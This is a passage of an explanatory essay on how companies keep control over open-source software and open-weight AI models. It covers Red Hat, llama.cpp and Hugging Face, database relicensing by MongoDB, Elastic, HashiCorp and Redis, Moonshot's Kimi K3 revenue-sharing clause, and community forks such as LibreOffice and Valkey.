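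Red Hat published its source code, so others could compile it and offer nearly the same system for free. The best-known copy was CentOS, which volunteers started in 2004. They could use the code but not the trademark, and after a letter from Red Hat's lawyers, the CentOS website began calling the company a "prominent North American Enterprise Linux vendor". Red Hat hired the main CentOS developers in 2014. In December 2020 it announced that it would end CentOS as an exact copy and continue it as CentOS Stream, a public version developed slightly ahead of the paid one.

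Other groups then started new copies of Red Hat's paid system. In June 2023 Red Hat stopped publishing that system's exact source code and gave it only to customers and partners. The GPL requires no more than that. Customers may still pass the code on, but Red Hat's subscription terms let it drop those who do.

Red Hat's programmers spend years adapting new fixes to old versions, which is dull work that few people do unpaid. Mike McGrath, who ran engineering for the system, defended the decision by arguing that companies that repackaged the result without adding anything made this work unsustainable.

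Critics replied that Red Hat also sells other people's work, and that thousands of outside programmers had contributed code on the understanding that everyone who received it could share it. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy thought the subscription terms were at best barely within what the GPL permits. The GPL forbids distributors to add restrictions to the rights it grants, and the threat of losing security updates looks a lot like such a restriction. No court has ruled on whether the terms violate the GPL. Red Hat argues that customers keep every right to the code they already have, and that no licence obliges a company to keep doing business with them.

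The restriction inconvenienced the makers of the copies but did not stop them. Rocky Linux got the source code from other places where Red Hat had to supply it. AlmaLinux gave up on an exact copy and aimed only to run the same programs. Customers who wanted to leave Red Hat had alternatives, unlike phone makers who needed the Play Store.

### Do models have the same control points?

Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, treats openness as a relationship between the company that releases a model and the companies that build on it, and expects the amount of control to vary from one relationship to another. Google and Red Hat certainly differ in this way. The control points that they and other software companies use apply to models to very different degrees:

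- **The roadmap.** Google decides what goes into Android and when outsiders see it. Model developers have even more control over their next version, since outsiders have no good way to send in an improvement. But a company that dislikes a developer's direction can often switch to another model, and a phone maker has only one Android.
- **The trademark.** This carries over poorly. Red Hat made CentOS take its name down, while Meta's Llama 3 licence required people who released a model based on Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Meta wanted the credit. A fine-tuned model works equally well under any name, and most people who use it inside another product never learn what it is called.
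- **The compatibility test.** Moonshot has published a test that compares how well different inference providers run its Kimi K2 model, because some of them ran it badly and customers blamed the model. A poor result may embarrass a provider. It does not cost the provider anything like the Play Store, because Moonshot has already given everyone the weights.
- **The bundled service.** Developers can keep the search tools, memory and apps around a model closed and offer them only with their own hosted version. So far others have been able to build substitutes. The Play Store is harder to replace because developers write apps for the store with the most users, and users want the store with the most apps. A developer whose agents depended on a large closed marketplace of tools might get closer to Google's position.
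- **The contributor agreement.** Some companies ask outside programmers to sign over enough rights for the company to change the licence later. MongoDB had such agreements when it dropped the AGPL. Red Hat could never do this with Linux, whose copyright belongs to thousands of people. Model developers hardly need these agreements, because outsiders contribute almost nothing to the weights.

Once people have the weights, a model developer still controls the roadmap but loses most of its other control. Companies or projects that make the software for running models may gain some of it, because the weights can't be used without that software.

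### Who controls the programs that run models

Many people who run models on their own computers use llama.cpp, either directly or inside more convenient programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023, after Meta released the first Llama. Meta's code was written for an Nvidia graphics card that cost about $1,600 or more. Running a model means moving billions of weights from memory to the processor for every word or so of output, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Gerganov's program stored the weights less precisely, using as few as four bits each. At four bits, a model with seven billion weights took up about 3.5 gigabytes and fitted in an ordinary computer's memory.

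*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, August 2026) studies who develops llama.cpp. The researchers sorted 7,681 contributions accepted between March 2023 and March 2026 by the part of the program they changed, and tried to identify each contributor's employer. They argue that running models at home or in the office reduces dependence on cloud companies but moves control to chip makers, model distributors and the program's core maintainers.

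Individual contributors made about 65% of the accepted changes in the earliest quarters and about 30% by 2026, as the share made by companies and the core team grew. Companies that release weights usually leave it to others to make them run on a laptop. Among the 69 model families with at least five contributions, the typical developer had contributed nothing to the code for its own model, and all the developers together did 6.7% of the work.

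Code for Nvidia's cards received roughly 800 contributions, nearly twice as many as the code for Apple's chips, with about 420, but Nvidia's engineers wrote only a minority of the Nvidia code. The busiest individual contributor was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, working in a personal capacity. Presumably people write for Nvidia's cards because so many of them own one, and Nvidia benefits without directing the work. Its rivals AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads benefit too. They have added thin layers that translate Nvidia's commands for their own chips, which saves them from rewriting most of the code.

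Lee and colleagues give a stronger example in Vulkan, a shared standard for graphics chips from different makers. Nvidia's share of contributions to llama.cpp's Vulkan code rose from almost nothing to about half by 2026. One Nvidia contribution used a feature that exists only on Nvidia's hardware, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all hardware could follow. Nvidia is making this vendor-neutral code work especially well on its own cards. Still, adding code for Nvidia cards does not slow llama.cpp on AMD cards, and the study does not measure whether owners of other cards lost anything.

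### Hugging Face and the default path

Hugging Face, which runs the main website for publishing and downloading open models, hired Gerganov and the core llama.cpp team in February 2026. They had set up a small company in 2023 with money from two investors, but it had no obvious way to pay for full-time maintenance indefinitely. Hugging Face promised to keep llama.cpp under its permissive MIT licence.

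Hugging Face is now involved in every step of getting a model from its developer to a person's laptop. The developer uploads the weights to the company's site in the company's format. A script that Hugging Face contributed converts them into GGUF, the file format llama.cpp reads, and llama.cpp can download the result directly from the site. Lee and colleagues say Hugging Face is close to becoming an "obligatory passage point", a sociologist's term for a place that everyone has to go through.

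Hugging Face has little reason to become less open. It sells businesses managed hosting and private versions of its services, and it depends on everyone else seeing its site as neutral. Google, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and Intel have all invested in it, and it reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia so that no single investor could dominate it.

This neutrality has some value, but defaults matter even when people can ignore them, as the Android case showed. If llama.cpp offers Hugging Face's site first, most people will probably use it. Hugging Face can also decide which models to remove from the site or make easier to find.

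Google exerted much more control than this over phone manufacturers. It could take the Play Store away from a manufacturer's whole range of phones, and Hugging Face has no comparable penalty. Nobody has to promise Hugging Face not to use a rival site, and anyone with a GGUF file can give a friend a copy and run it offline. The evidence supports the claim that people who run open models depend on a few companies for the tools, but it does not yet include a case in which Hugging Face used that dependence to stop someone from running, changing or selling a model.

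The data could hardly have included one, because they end in March 2026, a month after the team joined Hugging Face. The other findings have limits too. Counting contributions gives a corrected typo the same weight as a month's work. The individuals' falling share does not mean that fewer individuals take part, because the project grew. The researchers worked out employers mainly from email addresses and GitHub profiles, which are often incomplete or out of date. They counted members of the project's own GitHub organisation as core team even if another company employed them, and IBM employs at least one. llama.cpp is also only one program, mostly for people who run models on their own machines, whereas most people use models running in somebody else's data centre.

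## Cloud hosting and the licences written against it

Most people who use a large open-weight model send text to a company that runs it in its own data centre, rather than downloading it themselves. Often a different company trained the model. Makers of open-source databases were in a similar position to these model developers in the 2010s, when cloud providers began selling access to the databases. Several database makers changed their licences in response, and some model developers now use similar terms.

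### How a host undercuts the author

A small company writes a database and publishes the code under an open-source licence, so programmers can try it without asking permission. As the database becomes popular, the company offers to run it for customers for a monthly fee. This is called a managed service, and it spares customers the tedious work of installing updates, making backups and replacing failed machines. The free code attracts customers to the service, and the company uses their fees to pay its programmers.

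Then a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) takes the same code and starts its own managed service, as the licence allows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running one customer's database costs $60 a month. The author charges $100 and spends $25 of that on writing the software, which leaves $15. The cloud provider doesn't have to pay for writing the software, so it can charge $80 and still keep $20.

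The provider has other advantages. It owns its servers, while the author probably rents them, quite possibly from the provider. Its customers can add the database to an existing account in a few minutes, whereas buying from a new supplier may take months of legal and security checks. The provider also gets the author's ongoing improvements to the code for free.

Cloud providers rightly answer that the authors chose these licences and owe much of their software's popularity to them. But most of the authors chose before anyone had built a large business on hosting other people's code.

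### MongoDB and the SSPL

MongoDB released its database under the AGPL, which requires a cloud host to publish its changes to the program but nothing else. MongoDB complained that some cloud providers, particularly in Asia, were testing the limits of that rule. In October 2018 it switched to its own licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL).

The important change is in section 13, which requires a company that offers the program, modified or not, to others as a service to publish the "Service Source Code". This includes the software the company uses for management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting, and it must be complete enough for an outsider to run the same service. The company must release all of it under the SSPL.

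A cloud provider that complied would give away much of what it sells. It might not be able to comply at all, because a service that runs on Linux arguably includes Linux, and putting Linux under the SSPL would require the agreement of thousands of copyright owners. In practice the clause bans hosting unless the host buys a commercial licence from MongoDB.

MongoDB asked the Open Source Initiative (OSI) to approve the SSPL. It could argue that the AGPL had already extended copyleft to software on a network and that the SSPL only went one step further. Critics in the review objected that the clause restricted separate programs, which the ninth condition of the Open Source Definition forbids, and singled out one line of business, which the sixth forbids. MongoDB withdrew the licence from review in March 2019. OSI later said that the SSPL was not an open-source licence and called licences of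 this kind "fauxpen".

In January 2019, less than three months after the change, Amazon launched DocumentDB, its own database, which accepted many of MongoDB's commands without needing MongoDB's code. Alibaba's cloud business instead signed an agreement with MongoDB that October to offer its newer versions. So the SSPL did get at least one large host to negotiate, though Amazon, the largest, avoided the licence.

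### Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis

Elastic makes the search engine Elasticsearch, whose core it published under the permissive Apache licence. AWS had sold a hosted version as Amazon Elasticsearch Service since 2015, and Elastic sued over the name in 2019. In January 2021 Elastic announced that it would let users choose between the SSPL and its own Elastic License for new versions. The Elastic License, which is much shorter and more direct, forbids anyone to provide the software to others as a hosted or managed service that gives them a substantial set of its features.

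HashiCorp's best-known product is Terraform, which sets up servers and networks from a written description. In August 2023 the company moved its products from the Mozilla licence to the Business Source License (BSL), a template developed by the database company MariaDB. Anyone may read and change BSL code and use it for testing. The software's author specifies which commercial uses are allowed and sets a date, at most four years after each version's release, when that version becomes open source.

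HashiCorp's licence allowed all commercial use except in hosted or embedded products that compete with its own. The most obvious targets were start-ups such as Spacelift and env0, not the big cloud providers. The wording also worried customers' lawyers, because a product that didn't compete with HashiCorp might start to when HashiCorp launched something new.

Redis is the least clear case of hosts wronging an author. Salvatore Sanfilippo wrote the database, which keeps its data in memory for speed, and published it under the permissive BSD licence. The company now called Redis began in 2011 as a host for the database and hired Sanfilippo only later. In March 2024 the company put new versions under a choice of the SSPL or a source-available licence that bans competing managed services. Microsoft made an agreement to keep offering Redis, but Amazon and Google did not.

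Elastic and Redis had publicly promised in 2018 that their core code would keep its open licence. The licence changes applied only to later versions, so others could continue developing the last open ones, as they did with OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey.

OSI raised much the same objection each time. It held that a company may sell software on whatever terms it likes, but should not call it open source if the licence bans hosting or competition, because such a ban discriminates against a field of endeavour. HashiCorp largely accepted this and called its new terms source-available.

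### Two returns to open source

Elastic added the AGPL as a third option in August 2024. Its founder, Shay Banon, argued that the restrictive licence had worked, because Amazon was now developing a separate product under a different name and customers no longer confused the two. Redis did the same on 1 May 2025. Its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said that Amazon and Google now maintained their own version, but admitted that the change to a restrictive licence had hurt the company's relations with its community.

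Sanfilippo had rejoined Redis five months before and found his colleagues already discussing a switch to the AGPL. He wanted the new data type he was writing to be open source. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in the blog collection *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* that he followed that work with fascination but didn't expect to use it often because of the licence. A company's sales figures don't show users who hold back because of its licence terms.

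Elastic and Redis returned to open source under the AGPL, the licence that MongoDB had abandoned as too weak. The AGPL does not stop Amazon from hosting either program. But by then Amazon had alternatives of its own and little reason to switch back, so the two companies gave up less than they would have a few years earlier. Both kept their restrictive licences as options for customers who prefer them.

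### Did relicensing raise revenue?

The companies defend these licences as a way to protect funding for development. MongoDB said it had spent more than $300 million on research and development over a decade, and that hosts could take most of the value of this work without paying for any of it. HashiCorp similarly complained that vendors built on its code and contributed little back. If such hosts take enough customers, the company that develops the software has to cut its programming staff, which also hurts the hosts' customers.

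In August 2024 Rachel Stephens of RedMonk examined the financial results of companies that had changed their licences, including MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp. She found no clear link between the change and faster growth in revenue or a higher company value. The companies' published accounts show why:

| Company | Growth in the financial year before | Growth in the financial year after |
|---|---|---|
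| MongoDB (changed October 2018) | 61%, year to January 2019 | 58%, year to January 2020 |
| Elastic (changed January 2021) | 42%, year to April 2021 | 42%, year to April 2022 |
| HashiCorp (changed August 2023) | 48%, year to January 2023 | 23%, year to January 2024 |

MongoDB and Elastic changed their licences late in the first year shown for them, and HashiCorp about halfway through the second, so the years do not separate cleanly into before and after the change. HashiCorp's growth was already slowing before it changed its licence in August 2023, as it was at many software companies when customers cut their spending.

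The licence changes may still have helped the companies that made them. Nobody knows how fast MongoDB would have grown if more hosts had sold its actual code, and a company that expects to lose customers may count steady growth as a success. MongoDB is the strongest example in favour of the changes. Its revenue passed $2 billion in the year to January 2025, and most of that came from its own hosted service. But the service was already growing quickly before the SSPL, and most of its customers presumably chose it because the people who wrote the database also ran it.

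HashiCorp is the weakest case. It went public in December 2021 at $80 a share, and in April 2024, eight months after the licence change, IBM agreed to buy it for $35 a share, or $6.4 billion. Most of the fall in its share price came before the change, so the BSL probably did not cause the fall, but it did not reverse it either.

### The same clause, written for weights

On 10 February, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced hosted versions of models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. Bedrock is Amazon's service for renting access to models. The licence for Moonshot's model, Kimi K2.5, required very large commercial products to display the model's name, but it did not entitle Moonshot to any of the money Amazon charged for running the model. The database companies had the same problem, though they had spent their money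 on programmers' salaries rather than on training a model.

Developers have tried several clauses to change this:

| Model and date | Whom the clause covers | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | Companies that, with their affiliates, had over 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release | Request a licence, which Meta may refuse |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Prominently display "Kimi K2" |
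| Devstral 2, December 2025 | Companies with over $20 million in worldwide revenue in the previous month | Do without, or get other terms from Mistral |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Companies that sell access to models and, with their affiliates, have revenue of over $20 million in any 12 months | Sign an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Large commercial users | Sign a separate agreement with Meta |

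Llama's limit of 700 million users dates from Llama 2 in 2023. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) counts a company's users once, on the day Meta releases the model, so a start-up that passes the limit later is not affected. The limit applies to a few giants such as Google and Apple. Nearly every specialised host has far fewer users, so the clause does little to solve the hosting problem except with the largest clouds.

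Kimi K2's rule is the mildest, and people disagree about whether it counts as a restriction. AboutCode's database of licence texts classifies it as "Permissive" in the entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. Willison says it does not meet the Open Source Definition, which seems right, since its terms depend on the size of the user's business.

Mistral, a French developer, went much further with Devstral 2, a model for writing code. A company whose revenue is above the limit has no rights under the licence, even to run the model privately for its own programmers. The limit also covers the revenue of "your employer", so an engineer at a large bank might not be allowed to try the model at home. Fine-tuned versions carry the same restriction, whoever made them.

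The Kimi K3 licence is aimed more precisely at hosts. The text in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the model's download page, defines "Model as a Service" as giving outsiders access to the model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A few cases show where the line falls:

- A hospital group with billions in revenue runs K3 on its own machines to summarise records for its staff. This is internal use, so it owes Moonshot nothing.
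- A start-up sells a program that uses K3 to draft contracts. The model is only one feature inside a product, so the start-up does not need an agreement. If the product grows past 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, it must display the name "Kimi K3".
- A website passes its customers' requests on to other companies that run K3. It does not need an agreement either, because the licence excludes "mere relaying".
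- A cloud provider rents out access to K3 and has revenue of more than $20 million a year from all its businesses together. It must sign.

In the last case, revenue from any source counts, including an affiliate's, so a small hosting service that belongs to a large company is covered from its first day. Once covered, a company needs an agreement for "any commercial purpose", not just for hosting. Amazon would need one to put K3 into a shopping assistant, while a retailer with no hosting business would not.

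The licence also exempts anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner". A company with a very popular app can therefore avoid displaying the Kimi name by buying access from a certified host, which should help certified hosts win business from the others. Moonshot's earlier test of Kimi hosts did not offer hosts this advantage.

Meta's Muse Model License has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free. The announcement gives no revenue or user limit. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse Spark Open was available from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as soon as it came out, so the terms evidently did not deter the big cloud providers.

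Both Meta and Mistral keep these restrictions for larger models. Mistral released the 24-billion-parameter version of Devstral 2 under Apache 2.0 but restricted the 123-billion-parameter version. Meta used Apache for the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* argues that this lost Meta almost no revenue, because it was never going to win much API business against free models of that size from Google, Alibaba and Mistral. Developers also have less hosting income to protect when people can run a model on a laptop. A model that needs a rack of servers will mostly reach customers through hosts, and a developer can hope to collect payment from a few dozen hosts much more easily than from a million laptop owners.

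### What Moonshot gets from the clouds

Meta was the first large developer to collect money this way. In July 2023 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that companies like Microsoft, Amazon and Google should pay Meta a portion of their revenue if they resold Llama, though he did not expect this to bring in much soon. A filing made public in a copyright case in March 2025 confirmed that Meta received a share of revenue from some companies that hosted Llama. Meta could treat this money as a small addition to its advertising income.

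Moonshot needs the money more. Gordon (2026) reports that it raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of over $20 billion, while it had over $200 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts. It is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors will want to know how a company that gives away its main product plans to make a profit.

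On 26 August Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3 (*Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, The Jerusalem Post). Reuters cited three unnamed people, who said the talks were at an early stage. Moonshot had already signed similar deals with some smaller clouds, and the Chinese services company Chinasoft had announced one in July. Alibaba, which owns part of Moonshot, was seeking such agreements for its own new model.

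When the weights came out, Willison found that most hosts charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Moonshot. A 30% share would give Moonshot 90 cents and $4.50 of those amounts. For Moonshot to earn another $200 million a year this way, its partners would have to sell about $670 million of access to K3.

The matching prices are unusual, because hosts of an open model usually try to undercut one another. Having to pay Moonshot a share would leave them less room to cut prices, but K3 is also expensive to run, so they may have had little room anyway.

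A share of revenue is hard to check from outside. Unresolved issues in the talks included the split itself, how to audit the number of tokens, and who would have access to data. Moonshot cannot see how much text passes through Amazon's machines, so it has to trust Amazon's count or get the right to inspect it. Customers may not like a Chinese developer having that right, even if it covers only the totals.

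Microsoft's customers could use K3 without waiting for the talks to finish, because Fireworks, a smaller host that sells on Microsoft's platform, already offered it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported this on 30 July, three days after the weights came out.

Amazon added K3 to Bedrock in September. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* ("Kimi's revenue sharing with overseas clouds takes effect"; 吕, 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Amazon's revenue-sharing deal with Moonshot was in place and that Moonshot's share depended on how much customers used the model. Alibaba's cloud had a similar arrangement. The report gives no percentage, so it is unclear how close Moonshot came to 30%. But Amazon had hosted K2.5 seven months earlier under a licence that entitled Moonshot to nothing, so the new clause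 seems to have worked, at least for this model.

### A contract gives governments something to regulate

Moonshot's clause may have made its business easier for the American government to restrict. When a host downloads weights under the MIT licence, it never has to deal with the developer. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official who specialises in export and transaction controls, has argued that courts might not let the government prohibit such downloads. They could treat a download as a transfer of information, which is exempt from some of these controls, rather than as a service or other transaction.

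A host that signs a revenue-sharing agreement is plainly doing business with a Chinese company. According to the newsletter Interconnected, two US government powers would then apply more clearly. Under a little-used rule on information and communications technology, the Commerce Department can block transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries on national security grounds. The government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list, which would bar Americans from doing business with it.

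The threat is plausible, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that he might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist. American officials accuse the company of using Anthropic's Fable model to help create K3 and of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to its own changes to the model's design. The wider proposal to ban Chinese models in the United States would not depend on the case against Moonshot.

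Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The low threshold increases Moonshot's income, but it also makes nearly all commercial hosting of K3 in the United States depend on contracts that the US government could forbid. After a ban, an American company could perhaps still run the weights internally, since that needs no agreement, but few can afford the hardware for such a large model. A higher threshold would have exposed fewer hosts to a ban, but Moonshot would have collected less money.

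MongoDB and Elastic had no comparable problem when they sold licences to clouds, although a MongoDB customer in a sanctioned country might have had one. The difference is mostly that Moonshot is Chinese. Meta can demand agreements from American clouds without giving the US government any new power over Llama or Muse.

### How hosting weights differs from hosting software

A company that hosts a database depends on the database's developer long after the first download, because people find security holes, new processors appear, and other programs change how they connect to it. When Elastic stopped releasing new versions under an open-source licence, Amazon had to start paying its own programmers to maintain the old code. That cost gives a company that changes its licence some leverage, even over customers who are happy with the software they have.

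Model weights need much less maintenance than software does. The software around a model needs security fixes, but it usually comes from someone other than the model's developer. Amazon can run K2.5 for as long as customers want it, and the file will work exactly as it did in February, so Moonshot's only strong leverage over a host is its next model.

That can still be a strong one, because customers move to better models quickly. Moonshot also avoided a weakness in the database companies' position by putting its terms on K3 from the first day. Amazon could continue Elasticsearch from an open version almost identical to the closed one, but no open version of K3 exists, and fine-tuning K2.5 will not turn it into K3.

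Moonshot's chances in court are less certain. MongoDB clearly owned the copyright in its code, but Moonshot may have to rely on a contract, which might not bind a host that got K3 from someone else. The large cloud companies have reasons not to test this, since they want early access to the next Kimi model and sell their own models under similar legal assumptions.

Moonshot also needs its hosts in a way that Elastic did not need Amazon. It lacks the machines to serve everyone itself, and many American companies would not send their data to a Chinese company's servers at any price. Closing the model is unattractive because, according to Interconnected, the first Kimi was closed and drew so little interest that Moonshot opened the later ones. So it makes sense for Moonshot to charge hosts a share of revenue, whereas Elastic and Redis mainly wanted competing hosts to stop.

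The share Moonshot can charge depends on other developers. When a company relicensed a database, the main free substitute was usually an older version of the same program, but a host that dislikes Moonshot's terms can choose among several strong competing models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, which Amazon added to Bedrock alongside K2.5, were released under the MIT licence, and Qwen3 Coder Next under Apache 2.0. Several leading Chinese models still have permissive licences like these. Willison made the same point about Llama in April 2025, when he thought Meta's licence was just restrictive enough to make some people choose another model.

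A host cannot replace K3 with just any of these models, because some customers will want K3 specifically and others will have tested their software only with it. But switching models is often easier than moving a company's records from one database to another. If Z.ai or DeepSeek releases a model as good as K3 under MIT, Amazon can offer it at a lower price without paying the developer anything, and Moonshot will probably have to accept a smaller share.

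## Forks: carrying on without the company

When Elastic put new versions of Elasticsearch under restrictive licences, Amazon took the last open version and continued it under another name. Programmers call an independent continuation like this a fork, and every open-source licence permits it.

### A threat that costs nothing to keep

The owner of a closed program can raise its price until customers would rather pay someone to write a replacement. If the code is open, customers can fork it and pay only for maintenance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 companies depend on a database. Writing a replacement would cost $50 million, or $1 million each, while maintaining a fork would cost $5 million a year, or $100,000 each. If the owner charges each company much more than $100,000 a year, all 50 have a reason to leave.

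The calculation holds only if the companies act together. One company alone would have to pay the whole $5 million, so each would prefer the others to go first. Starting a fork also splits a community. David Wheeler, a programmer quoted in Dawn Foster's *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024), compares it to a parliamentary vote of no confidence, because the people leaving ask everyone else to abandon the current leaders.

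Successful threats to fork are hard to count, since a company that drops a plan for fear of a fork leaves nothing to study. Some threats clearly fail. HashiCorp kept its licence change even after more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals backed a manifesto asking the company to reverse it. Redis seems to have expected a fork from the start. According to FOSS Force, the Redis chief executive told TechCrunch, "I wouldn't be surprised if Amazon sponsors a fork." So the right to fork gives an owner a reason to avoid an unpopular decision, but the owner may still go ahead.

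The licence gives a fork its code, but a fork also needs people who understand that code, money to pay them, and a name that users will trust. This is probably why most licence changes don't lead to a fork. Foster, of CHAOSS, a project that measures the health of open-source communities, counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to non-open licences since 2018. Those changes led to only five lasting forks, all after decisions by Elastic, HashiCorp or Redis, and none after MongoDB's change.

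### LibreOffice leaves Oracle

OpenOffice.org was a free office suite that Oracle acquired with Sun Microsystems in 2010. Its volunteers wanted an independent foundation to own it. According to *A brief history of LibreOffice*, the most active French and German volunteers began preparing a fork in early 2010 with independent programmers and some from the Linux company SUSE. In September they announced the Document Foundation and LibreOffice. Oracle responded by pushing the foundation's members off the OpenOffice council. The first stable version of LibreOffice came out four months after the split.

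Gamalielsson and Lundell (2012), in *Long-Term Sustainability of Open Source Software Communities beyond a Fork*, compared the 15 months before the split with the 15 months after it. The number of people changing the code rose from 148 to 424, and the number of affiliations rose from 52 to 194. They worked out affiliations mainly from email addresses, so 194 is not a count of companies. Red Hat became the largest contributor.

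The newcomers mattered less than these figures suggest. The 102 people who worked on the code both before and after the split had made 94% of all changes since 2000, while the 325 who arrived afterwards had made 2.5%. LibreOffice succeeded largely because experienced programmers moved to it.

The developers who left OpenOffice to start LibreOffice could not take the name with them. Oracle gave up on OpenOffice in 2011 and handed it to the Apache Software Foundation, where development slowed badly, but Apache's version still passed 100 million downloads by 2014. LibreOffice has since done well, with 44.8 million downloads in 2025 according to Linuxiac's *LibreOffice Downloads Hit an All-Time High in 2025* (2026), although one person may download several versions.

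Volunteers led the departure, but paid programmers now make most of the changes. According to Vignoli's *State of the Project* (2026), 228 volunteers made 22% of the changes in the year to September 2026, 11 foundation employees made 41%, and 58 people at seven companies made 37%.

The foundation has also faced a dispute over who controls it. In 2026 it removed about 30 people connected with Collabora, a company that sells products based on LibreOffice, from its membership. They could still contribute code but no longer vote. Brockmeier (2026), in *Digging into drama at The Document Foundation*, reports that Collabora's staff had written 43% of the previous year's patches. The foundation said it had to protect its charitable status, because earlier boards had awarded contracts to companies with representatives on the board. Thorsten Behrens, one of LibreOffice's founders and now at Collabora,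 called the removals a power grab ahead of overdue elections.

The foundation has not published the audits it relies on, so outsiders cannot judge whether it needed to go so far. Collabora responded by announcing its own cut-down office suite and saying it would do less work on LibreOffice, which showed that the programmers who had left Oracle could leave their own foundation too.

### Three forks after licence changes

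Foster looked at who wrote the code before and after the changes at Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis. The table counts people who made at least ten changes to Elasticsearch or OpenSearch, or at least five to the other projects.

| Original and fork | Original, year before | Original, afterwards | Fork, at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, OpenSearch | 67 employees, 3 outsiders | 65 employees, 2 outsiders in a year | 7 Amazon employees, 2 others in a year |
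| Terraform, OpenTofu | 21 employees, 2 outsiders | 24 employees, 2 outsiders in a year | 31 people at 11 organisations in a year |
| Redis, Valkey | 6 employees, 12 outsiders | 7 employees, no outsiders in six months | 29 people at 10 organisations in six months |

Elastic and HashiCorp had few outside contributors, but outsiders had made more than half of the changes to Redis. All of the regular outside contributors to Redis stopped after its licence changed, and many moved to Valkey, a fork that started eight days after the change. Foster (2026), in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, counts 52 regular contributors in Valkey's first year, of whom 22 had worked on Redis.

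OpenTofu had no such head start. None of its regular contributors had worked on Terraform before, so they had to learn the code after taking it over. They succeeded, which suggests that a fork can do without the original programmers if somebody pays others for long enough to learn.

Usage is harder to measure, so Foster uses GitHub activity as a rough substitute. Foster finds that some users left the relicensed projects, more noticeably for OpenTofu and Valkey than for OpenSearch. Amazon's *Valkey turns two* reports 100 million downloads of Valkey's packaged version and nearly double Redis's pace of development. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) finds that Valkey develops only slightly faster than Redis in most months. Some of the difference may arise because Amazon counts contributors and accepted proposals, while RedMonk counts individual changes. RedMonk, which has Amazon as a client,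 still thinks Valkey is unusual because most forks decline soon after they begin.

### Whose power does a corporate fork check?

OpenSearch began as an Amazon project. In its first year, Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of the new lines of code, and three years later they still wrote 63%. Anyone could run, change or sell OpenSearch, while Elastic no longer allowed this for its newest code. But Amazon decided what went into the next version until September 2024, when it handed the project to the Linux Foundation, so users who left Elastic before then had moved to a project controlled by another, much larger company.

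Valkey has belonged to the Linux Foundation from the beginning, so Amazon cannot change its licence alone or take the name away from others. RedMonk found 30 contributors from Amazon, far more than from any other company, but Google, Alibaba, ByteDance and Aiven each had at least three. Several of these companies also sell hosted versions that compete with Amazon's.

The Valkey fork limited what Redis could charge for, but it also strengthened Amazon's position. AWS says that tens of thousands of customers have moved to Valkey on its hosting service, and Amazon owes Redis nothing for them. Foster's 2026 slides describe relicensing as a way for a small company to take power from the cloud providers, and a fork as a way for the weaker side to take it back. But the companies backing Valkey included some of the largest in the world.

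OpenTofu is a better example of a check on corporate power. Spacelift, env0 and Scalr, three much smaller competitors of HashiCorp, wrote about 80% of the new code in its first year. The licence change threatened their businesses. Ordinary users got an open version of Terraform without organising or paying for it, but they might have got nothing if no company had shared their interest.

### What a downloaded model protects

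A company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them whatever the developer does next. Customers of a closed model have no such protection. Stanford HAI reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline under an export-control order. A similar order to an open-weight developer would not remove the copies on other people's machines, although a government could try to ban their use. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) points out that Meta's Llama licence is revocable, and revoking it could make further use unlawful but would not delete the downloaded files.

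Open weights also protect users against price rises, if they can afford the machines to run the model. Renting the eighteen GPUs needed to hold Kimi K3 would cost about $400,000 a year at $2.50 per GPU-hour. A bank with a large AI bill could reasonably pay that, but a small shop could not and would have to find another host. If a model runs on a laptop, nearly everyone can avoid a price rise by running it themselves.

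Users can change the model as well as keep it. In 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, then published the retrained model. DeepSeek itself had built six small models on weights from Alibaba and Meta.

Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, went further in March 2026 by releasing a coding model called Composer 2. Developers soon noticed signs that Cursor had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this and admitted it should have said so at the start. According to one of its employees, the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model, and Cursor paid for the rest.

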